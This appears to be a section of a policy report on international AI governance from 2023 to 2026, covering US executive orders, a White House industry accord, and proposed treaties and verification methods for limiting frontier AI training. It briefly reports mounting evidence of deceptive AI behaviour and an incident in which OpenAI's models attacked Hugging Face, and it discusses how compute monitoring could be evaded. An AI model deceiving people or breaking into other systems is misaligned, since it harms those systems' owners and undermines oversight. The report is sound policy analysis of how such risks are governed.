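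Balance does not explain everything, however. Transformer reports that Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said that there was "no evidence" for them. That is a factual claim, and it contradicts the Bletchley Declaration, which France had endorsed fifteen months earlier and which accepted that serious and even catastrophic harm was possible. Transformer's reporter replied that evidence of deceptive behaviour in AI systems was mounting. The organisers could have put the disagreement to the scientists who had just finished reviewing the evidence, but they gave those scientists a back room in the official programme.

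## The United States position, 2023 to 2026

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so international limits on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States. The US position changed sharply when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025, and it shifted again during 2026. How much the first change set back international cooperation depends on how far the Biden administration had been willing to go.

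### What the Biden administration supported

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. In the order, Biden wrote that AI held potential for "both promise and peril", and he listed dangers including fraud, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security.

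For the largest models, the order created duties to test and report. Biden took his authority for them from the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, describes as a Cold War-era law for securing the nation's defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a law firm's summary, companies would have had to report every quarter on two things:

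- any AI model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations;
- any computing cluster with very fast internal connections that could perform at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

The second item would have given officials early warning, since a cluster of that size, running at full capacity, needs about eleven and a half days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies would have reported their plans for the following six months, and officials would then have sent further questions. The government would have learned much about what companies were building, but the rule would have given it no power to stop them. The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office.

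The order also reached beyond American companies. In the White House's *An Executive Order Taking Additional Steps to Deal with the National Emergency* (2023), Biden notified Congress of reporting duties covering foreign users of American cloud computing. He imposed these under emergency powers, without asking any other government to agree. He also restricted chip sales to China unilaterally.

Biden's government was more flexible with friendly governments. It endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, created a testing institute and chaired the first meeting of the institutes' network. In a memorandum on AI and national security, summarised in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, it told agencies to "foster global AI governance". In September 2024 the United States also signed the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI, but the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the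 rule of law, and sets no limit on how powerful a model may be. Biden never sent it to the Senate for approval.

The Biden administration is not known to have proposed a binding international limit on frontier models. It came closest at Seoul, where ministers stated an ambition to develop proposals on risk thresholds, but it left office three weeks before the deadline without having produced any. Its supporters can fairly say that it was laying the groundwork, since governments can hardly agree on a limit before they can measure what they are limiting. Even so, the record shows that the administration was willing to discuss common standards but had not decided whether it would ever accept common limits.

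### The revocation

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The reporting duties lost their basis, and the Commerce Department's rule never took effect. On 23 January he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes Order 14179 as favoring fewer regulatory burdens and more innovation.

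There was a reasonable argument for the change. Congress had never voted for the duties, and a law made for defence production is an odd basis for supervising chatbots. Biden had also covered the largest models in the same order as discrimination and disinformation, which gave opponents of the social policies a reason to cancel the whole order. The objection is that Trump went a long time without replacing the part on severe risks. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reports that more than 16 months passed before he issued a fuller order of his own on AI oversight.

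### Vance's argument in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest early account of the new policy on 11 February 2025 at the Paris summit, whose statement he declined to sign. He told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, later described the speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

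Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He was aiming mostly at European law, where the worry is plausible because a young company can fail while it waits for lawyers. The warning is less convincing as a criticism of Biden's executive order. American developers expanded quickly during the fifteen months it was in force, so its reporting duties evidently did not kill the industry, though this is weak evidence about the effect of heavier rules.

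Vance also argued that safety rules favour large, established companies that can afford to comply, and that governments should be suspicious when such companies ask for regulation. This is a standard concern in the economics of regulation, but whether it applies depends on how officials draft a rule. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have covered only developers with enormous budgets, which is the reverse of what he feared. A duty that applied to every model, however small, would have been open to his criticism.

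Vance also said that American AI had to stay free of ideological bias and that his government would not let anyone turn it into a tool of censorship. This concern had some basis in earlier texts, since Biden's order and the Bletchley Declaration both mentioned bias and disinformation, and a rule against disinformation requires somebody to decide what is true. But the argument doesn't apply to the dangers that ministers had singled out at Seoul, because testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has no bearing on political speech.

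Finally, Vance warned that authoritarian states were exporting cheap, subsidised technology and using AI for surveillance, and that countries which bought it would lose their independence. On this view, whatever slowed American companies would help China. The same reasoning has shaped the administration's policy ever since. But the danger of falling behind a rival is a reason to refuse unilateral limits, not in itself a reason to refuse limits that also bind the rival. The usual purpose of an arms control treaty is to let both sides slow down together. To reject a joint agreement, the administration needs a further claim, such as that China would cheat, that nobody could detect the cheating, or that China would dominate whatever body ran the agreement.

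### The AI Action Plan and the United Nations

The administration made part of that claim in *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, which called winning the AI race a national security and economic imperative, as GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported. Internationally, the plan aims mainly to have American companies sell complete packages of AI technology abroad and to deny advanced technology to US adversaries. Alongside the plan, Trump signed an order to create the American AI Exports Program, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) identifies export controls, protection of intellectual property and national security screening as the tools for denying technology to adversaries.

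America's AI Action Plan supported cooperation among like-minded countries, but said that too many international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. It committed the government to countering that influence. It also kept some of the work on severe risks, including government evaluation of frontier models for dangers to national security, but treated these risks as a matter for American agencies.

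In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to verify compliance. This would have given the treaty the checks it has always lacked, but it concerned pathogens and did not cover AI models. The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI.

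One objection is that a country cannot easily counter Chinese influence in forums whose purpose it rejects. At the 2025 summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, Xi Jinping promoted a Chinese proposal for a world AI organisation that could set governance rules. According to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, Trump had already flown home. The administration can reply that it loses little by being absent. Speaking about trade at the time, Heo Yoon, a professor of international trade, said few countries believed in a new order that excluded the United States. That is probably even truer of frontier AI. But if so, an American refusal is almost a veto, because other governments cannot simply carry on without Washington.

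### "We totally reject global governance of AI"

Kratsios made the administration's case at greatest length on 20 February 2026 in New Delhi, where he led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the delegates, adding that the administration had often said so.

1. International meetings on AI, including the UN's dialogue on AI governance, keep up "a general atmosphere of fear". Fear could leave AI undeveloped, as it did nuclear power for decades.
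2. Concern about risk becomes an excuse for bureaucracy and central control, and central control makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny.
3. Attention to "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.
4. Governance should respond to the needs of particular people, and so it "must be local". International efforts are either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination.

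He said that frameworks protecting the public were necessary to earn its trust, and he preferred rules for particular uses and industries, built on existing law. He also announced programmes to help other countries buy American AI, with a volunteer corps of technical specialists and finance from several government agencies. He promised these countries "real AI sovereignty", meaning national control over AI systems within their borders.

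The comparison with nuclear power can support either side. Public fear did hold the industry back in several countries. But nuclear power also has the best-known system of international inspection, which helps states sell reactors to one another without spreading the means to make bombs. A supporter of global AI rules could cite the same history to argue that inspection makes trade possible.

The claim about symbolic efforts is harder to dismiss, given how little governments committed to at Bletchley and Paris. But an agreement too weak to matter cannot also be a serious sacrifice of self-determination, so the two complaints must apply to different agreements, and Kratsios did not identify any that had gone too far. The United States also signed the summit's declaration, as Brookings, a Washington research institution, noted with some surprise. The administration was evidently prepared to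 join a voluntary text that suited its aims.

The administration used "local" control to mean national control, and it had been trying to limit state regulation of AI at home. Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley Campaign to Win Trump Over on AI Regulation* describes an Oval Office meeting in November 2025 at which Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told Trump that a patchwork of state laws could make America lose the AI race. A December order against state AI rules followed. Some of Trump's allies objected, including Senator Josh Hawley and the former strategist Steve Bannon, who saw barring state laws as a gift to technology companies.

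Buying countries also had reason to question how much independence they were getting. Britain found this seven months later, when the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from British testers.

### The order of June 2026

The administration moved back towards oversight of frontier models on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He encouraged developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release, and to give some operators of critical infrastructure limited early access. Defense One (2026) reported that the White House had dropped an earlier draft with a 90-day period two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. The final order forbids federal agencies to require a licence or prior clearance for AI products.

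The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for members of Congress, finds that some tasks in the new order resemble those in Biden's, and describes the new order as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing licensing. Anthropic, whose Mythos model was then open only to a small group of trusted partners, called the order "an important step", and OpenAI and Google used similar words, according to Fortune (2026). The companies had little to object to once the longer review period was gone, though their approval does not prove that the order was weak.

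### The dispute over guardrails

By September, the industry itself was calling for rules. In July, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for more caution. Trump replied two days later that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. CBS News could not tell which rules he meant (*Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

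The administration does have some real power over AI companies. The Korea Times reported that it had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and that the Pentagon had tried to label the company's models a security risk. Trump was defending the president's power to decide case by case, rather than control by general rules. This approach allows a government to act fast, but companies cannot know in advance what they may do, and foreign governments cannot build an agreement on decisions that may change from week to week.

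Vance told reporters the same day that there were "obviously risks to AI", but that companies begging for regulation felt like "a Trojan horse". He had made the same argument about incumbents in Paris. It only partly fit the calls for caution, since Amodei was asking for his own company to slow down as well as its rivals. But the suspicion had some basis, because a joint slowdown would do the least harm to the companies already ahead.

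### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after Trump dismissed guardrails, he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary set of guardrails. The executives were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

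Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess it independently, and a committee of independent board members will oversee it all.

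The accord and the two executive orders compare as follows.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding duties under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| What developers do | Test the largest models and report to the government | Give the government access 30 days before release | Run internal controls and hire an outside auditor |
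| Who checks | Federal officials | Federal officials | An auditor working with the company, and the company's own board |
| Power to stop a release | None | None; the order forbids licensing | None for the government |

The accord covers more of how companies run themselves than either order does, but it gives the government a smaller role. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits on quite different terms. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write the industry's standards, which fits poorly with Vance's warning about incumbents. The administration left the rules to some of the largest companies in the field two weeks after he had compared their requests for rules to a Trojan horse. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence'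 executive order and industry accord*, reports that at the signing Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories went a little further, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The administration followed up on the accord. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in early October, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force had told AI companies to report incidents. On 3 December officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would only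 "aim" to hold the first board committee meetings by then.

By the tests used here for a working proposal, the accord does better than any of the summit texts. It names actions, the companies responsible and, since December, deadlines. It does less well on checking, because each company may choose an auditor that suits it and faces no stated penalty for breaking its word. No other government is a party to it, and it does not include Chinese or European developers, Microsoft or Amazon. The administration reached a plan with deadlines less than three months after the signing, which suggests that ministers could have put far more detail into the Seoul promise had they wanted to.

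### What changed, and what did not

The administration's language about risk has changed most. In February 2026 Kratsios still criticised a focus on "speculative risks". In November Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the dangers were manageable and said, "I don't mind guardrails" (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, provided that they did not let China pull far ahead. Beijing, he claimed, imposed no restrictions of this kind.

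That last claim is wrong as stated. China has had binding rules on public generative AI services since 2023, including security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. The rules deal largely with content and political control, so Trump may have meant that China does not restrain the development of powerful models, which would be easier to defend.

The summer's incidents probably explain some of the shift, and domestic politics explains some of the rest. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Trump gave his interview within days of the result.

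Washington has also changed its dealings with China, agreeing in September to hold a dialogue with Beijing on advanced AI and relaxing some of its controls on chips. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, Lau and colleagues report, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals are hard to reconcile with the argument that America cannot accept limits because of the race with China, since a government that believed the race was decisive would probably withhold the chips first. The administration has since tightened some controls, closing a loophole in November that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad.

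US opposition to international AI rules has not changed. On 19 November Trump addressed APEC leaders in Shenzhen, hours before he was due to meet Xi. *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) quotes him calling AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," he said, and promised not to allow it. He did not explain what would count as globalist, though a UN agency would and a treaty between two governments might not.

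The administration does sign international agreements on AI when they serve security or trade. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. None of the declaration's reported aims would limit what the signatories' companies may build.

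Biden and Trump differ less on binding limits than their rhetoric suggests. Biden never proposed any for frontier models, and Trump rules them out. In January 2025 the United States stopped taking part in the slow work that might have led to a proposal, such as setting the promised thresholds. It also ended the domestic reporting that would have shown officials which models a limit should cover. It is impossible to know whether Biden would eventually have proposed a limit.

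The next Congress may restore some of the domestic policy. Lau and colleagues describe a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety and a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. These plans concern only American law. A treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and the Democrats will have about 56 of the 100 seats.

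## Proposals for a treaty or an international agency

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers and campaigners proposed an inspection agency, treaties to limit or halt the training of large models, and a world organisation to set binding standards. These plans were much stricter than anything governments signed at the summits, and several included exact limits, checks and penalties, which the summit texts lacked. If Washington and Beijing had backed one of these plans and later dropped it, there would be a strong case that governments had retreated.

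### An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, writes standards for handling nuclear material, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported a similar body for AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also lists academics, companies, several states and the Pope among the early supporters, but acknowledges that nobody offered a substantive proposal at the time.

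Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, tried to supply one in September 2024. He starts with regulation inside each country and adds the international parts later. A company that wanted to train a very large model would eventually go through four steps:

1. The company notifies its government before the training run starts.
2. It submits an assessment of the risks. Later, regulators might have to approve each run in advance, as they do for rocket launches.
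3. The data centre reports how much its chips are working, and auditors may visit the largest sites.
4. Independent testers examine the model, and regulators may eventually decide whether the company can release it.

An International AI Agency would write common standards for these national systems and check that countries applied them. At first its staff would only compare companies' published documents with the rules and with the findings of the testing institutes. They would then try remote monitoring and, in the last stage, inspect data centres. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote research and share the benefits of the technology, which would give countries without large AI companies a reason to join.

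The plan measures models by the number of computing operations used to train them, as the EU's AI Act does. A regulator can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their working speed and the length of the training run. By Belfield's figures, GPT-2 took about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations and GPT-4 took 10,000 times as many. He would regulate models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, five times the GPT-4 figure, and raise the limit over time so that the rules only ever covered a few systems.

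He admits that a limit on dangerous abilities would be more direct. But developers know the size of a training run before it starts, and they often discover what a model can do only after training it.

The penalty would come from a second agreement, Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards. The agency would help to establish whether a country complied. The agreement is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars its members from exporting nuclear material to states that have not accepted IAEA safeguards.

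Cutting off a country's supply of advanced chips could work under a treaty with few members, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the key steps in making them. The cutoff would also hurt, because the chips go out of date within a few years, so the country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

Belfield answers three objections to the comparison with nuclear energy. One is that the main powers agreed on the danger of nuclear energy in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. He replies that government testing will produce the missing evidence. That was reasonable in 2024, but the biology trial of 2025 showed that a large, careful test can still be inconclusive.

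Critics also say that inspectors can find uranium but not software. Belfield accepts this for a finished model, but he points out that training one needs a huge and visible site. He estimates that the largest training run feasible in 2030 would use five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. His argument holds for training, but inspecting training sites offers no protection once a company has released a model openly or a thief has copied it.

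Some critics call the IAEA a failure, but he replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for breaches. He adds that 178 of the UN's 193 member states now belong to it, although its model agreement on inspections came about thirteen years after its founding. This slow growth is encouraging for an agency that starts small, but AI develops so fast that thirteen years would be a long time to wait.

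Belfield set out a path to the agency in five phases. The testing institutes would evaluate the models of 2025, the institutes would learn to work together as a network, governments would agree on safeguards at the summits, and monitoring and trial inspections would follow. Governments partly carried out the first two phases but stopped at the third, the first that required them to agree on a rule. It depended on their promise at Seoul to develop risk thresholds, which Belfield quoted as the next step, and they missed the deadline five months after he wrote.

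Even so, Belfield thought American distrust of China, Chinese anger at the chip restrictions and fears of espionage would probably limit the agency to the United States and its allies. He also assumed the restrictions on selling chips to China would last, because both American parties supported them. The Trump administration has since approved some of those sales, and a country that can hope to buy the chips anyway has less reason to let inspectors in.

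Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter version in 2023. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization checks how countries oversee aviation. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would avoid sending foreign inspectors into private data centres, but it would rely on each government to police its own companies honestly.

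### Draft treaties to limit or halt development

The treaty drafts set much lower limits than the agency plans. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, proposed a worldwide moratorium on training above a set amount of computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of such proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), gives the limit as 10<sup>21</sup> operations, with a meeting in Geneva at least once a year to revise it. On Belfield's figures, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would have exceeded this limit. The draft would have stopped almost the whole industry, which helps explain why it had little prospect of adoption in the month of the Bletchley summit.

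A proposed Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, also from 2023, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop work towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, and each could independently check on the other.

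The draft prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two openly released models of 2025, took four to five times as many operations as the upper limit. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

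Countries would respond to a breach first with diplomacy and sanctions, then with other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms control agreements, so they seem to leave room for sabotage or force.

The most controversial part of the draft restricts research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computing power alone would soon fail. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would need only 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and developers could train it without asking permission. A single invention can also lower the requirement sharply, as the transformer,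 the design behind today's language models, did when it cut the requirement about sevenfold.

Governments would be right to worry about the plan's drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that it gives up useful AI abilities, surrenders the American lead and could help authoritarian governments, since it involves tracking researchers and centralising chips. They reply that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument will persuade only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because other governments will see surveillance and lost business with no benefit in return.

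Their case for including both powers is stronger. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both powers paused without worldwide enforcement, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they explain why neither government would gain much by stopping alone.

**A conditional pause.** Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a milder treaty in March 2025. Government safety institutes would set a threshold for computing power and test every model above it, during and after training. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk of misuse or loss of control, its government would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and management. The treaty would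 ideally cover both military and civilian models.

This requires less of governments at the outset, because nobody has to stop development until a test gives a reason to. But the treaty leaves the institutes to define the danger signs, which ministers failed to do after Seoul. Scholefield and colleagues write in one provision that institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while the next provision requires governments to pause development if institutes determine that it does. A model with inconclusive results would fall short of the first provision without triggering a pause under the second.

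Luca Righetti wants tests that would prove danger clearly enough to justify a pause, such as a trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil, by contrast, want developers to show that a model is safe. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, so most models would go ahead under Righetti's approach and wait under Miotti and Wasil's.

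| | Belfield's agency | Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty | Scher and colleagues' halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2024 | March 2025 | November 2025 |
| Computing limit | 10<sup>26</sup>, rising over time | The institutes decide | 10<sup>22</sup> for approval; 10<sup>24</sup> for the ban |
| Above the limit | Notice, risk assessment and possibly approval | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | No training |
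| Who checks | National regulators, then the agency | Safety institutes, auditors and perhaps international inspectors | The coalition, with separate American and Chinese checks |
| Response to a breach | Loss of access to advanced chips | Each government enforces the rules at home | Sanctions, then disruption of the work |
| China | Probably outside | Must join | Leads with the United States |

No government appears to have sponsored any of these drafts. On this report's tests, they do well at naming specific actions and providing for checks, and two also do well on consequences. They fail the test of acceptance by the United States and China. This result would be expected if governments never had a shared plan.

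Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their proposed treaty "does not exist today" and suggest starting with small steps to build confidence. They do not claim to be reviving a lost agreement. This gives some support to the first explanation, since it shows that the obstacle is now a lack of will rather than a lack of drafts. But nothing suggests that either power was ready for such a treaty in 2023, so the lack of will today does not show that they lost it.

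### The World AI Organization and the United Nations

The proposal that came closest to having government backing was from France's national AI commission, which advised the government. In March 2024 it recommended a World AI Organization (*Organisation mondiale de l'IA*), which, according to Belfield, would define binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The commission also recommended a €500 million international fund for public interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Its co-chair, Anne Bouverot, called for all three to start at the Paris summit, which she later organised.

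The fund has a recognisable successor in Current AI, a venture France helped to pay for, but the World AI Organization has no successor. France did not include the organisation among the main results it proposed in November 2024, and the final Paris statement does not create or request a new organisation.

France therefore kept the plan's spending but dropped its binding rules before Donald Trump returned to office. It is unclear whether President Macron's government ever intended to propose the organisation to other governments. Officials may have consulted them and found no support, or may have thought that auditing rules would conflict with a summit meant to attract investors. The commission's recommendation never became a government proposal, and no text set out the organisation's members, powers or budget.

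China went further in 2025, when Xi Jinping promoted a plan for a world AI organisation. The plan matters more than the French idea because China is one of the two leading AI powers. Public accounts of it describe cooperation and rule-making, but not the inspections or limits on training that researchers had proposed. The United States had by then rejected global governance of AI altogether.

At the United Nations, Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with experts from governments, business and universities. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, the body decided not to recommend an international AI agency yet. It instead proposed a small AI office within the UN Secretariat, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments.

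The body's main reason was that the need for an agency depended on how the risks developed. If they became more serious and more concentrated, governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. The body also warned that, because of AI's speed and opacity, a response that waited for a visible threat could come too late. These points are hard to reconcile, because if an agency takes a decade to become effective, as the IAEA did, governments would have to begin well before they were sure they needed it.

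The advisory body's decision weakens the claim that a workable plan for an agency was available in 2024. Guterres had publicly supported the idea, but his own experts studied it for almost a year and advised against acting on it yet. Governments then took up the panel and the dialogue, the recommendations that required the least of them.

Some specialists thought the summits could do more with modest changes. Velasco and colleagues proposed a small permanent team to support each host, and a coordinating group of the previous, current and next hosts. A core group of countries with advanced AI industries would agree a multi-year agenda and meet between summits to follow up on promises. Representatives of the earlier hosts took part in the workshop behind their memo, and one of the memo's main authors, Henry de Zoete, later became director of the British testing institute.

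This would have been easier to adopt than a treaty. It might also have made someone responsible for the Seoul promise, because the team could have asked each government for its draft thresholds. But it covers only how governments meet, and leaves them to decide what to agree on.

### How governments could check compliance

Many of these plans depend on verification, and computing power is a popular basis for rules because it is easier to check than software. Scholefield and colleagues rank the main verification methods by feasibility. The table starts with the easiest and adds company reports, which Scholefield and colleagues think governments could require soon.

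| Method | How it works | State of readiness in 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and financial records | Officials trace shipments of chips and payments for them | Available, using existing records |
| Company reports | Chip sellers report transfers; cloud providers identify their customers and report heavy use | Governments could require this soon |
| Remote sensing | Satellites, infrared images and electricity use reveal large data centres | Available, and needs no permission |
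| Inspections | Inspectors visit sites routinely or at short notice | Established in other fields; politically hard |
| Features built into chips | Chips report their location, limit how they connect or stop working without a permit | Needs more research, and old chips may need replacing or refitting |

The first methods can find a large data centre but cannot show what its operators are doing there. Belfield describes a remote check that goes further, in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only that the chip is occupied, which protects trade secrets but does not reveal whether the chip is training a new model or running an old one for customers.

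He also describes checking a chip's location by having a computer at a known place send it a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time must be less than 150 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but not nearer. Belfield thought that a register of advanced chips could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

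Inspection is harder for political reasons. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to foreign inspectors held up arms control for years. When the superpowers reached agreements in the early 1970s, each side relied on its own satellites and intelligence. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies have similar secrets to protect.

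Work published in 2025 was less encouraging. Belfield's register would track advanced chips from the factory to their destruction, but it would rely on companies to report each transfer. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the total number of unmonitored chips, including those that companies already own. Governments would have to find these through intelligence, electricity records, informers and inspections. Scher and colleagues think a voluntary declaration would fail because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips.

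They also think remote checks are too immature to rely on. An owner could, for example, decline to install the software that makes a chip report its activity. For now, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) tries to design a "pause button" for large training runs. It likewise found that the concrete mechanisms for a pause were underdeveloped.

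Even the strictest draft would leave some training runs hard to detect. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second in training, assuming low-precision arithmetic and half of its top speed. A cluster of 16, the largest that anyone could keep unmonitored under the superintelligence draft, would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in about two years. The limit on chips would therefore make the upper threshold fairly hard to cross in secret. Enforcing the lower threshold, above which developers must ask for approval, would depend much more on honesty, informers and interviews.

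Changes in how companies build AI have also made computing power harder to count. Researchers disagree about whether a limit should cover only a model's initial training or also later training and the computing power the model uses to answer questions. Newer reasoning models gain much of their ability from those later stages, so a company could stay under a limit on initial training alone and still produce a much stronger system.

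Location checks would also have missed the rental loophole that Washington closed in November 2026, because the chips that Chinese developers rented abroad were in their recorded locations. Only the cloud company knew who was using them, so reports on customers are at least as important as sophisticated hardware.

These difficulties matter most for a strict treaty, because one hidden project could defeat its purpose. A modest agreement to declare large data centres and notify other governments of the biggest training runs could have relied at first on satellites, customs data and company reports, all of which existed in 2023. The Biden administration was already planning to collect some of this information at home. A lack of technology does not explain why governments never proposed to share this information.

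### The binding treaty that governments did adopt

Governments concluded one binding treaty on AI in this period, though it was not about the dangers raised at Bletchley. The treaty, a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, took two years to negotiate. It came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the EU and 11 non-members, including the United States and the Vatican, took part in the negotiations alongside the members. Foreign ministers adopted the convention in May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

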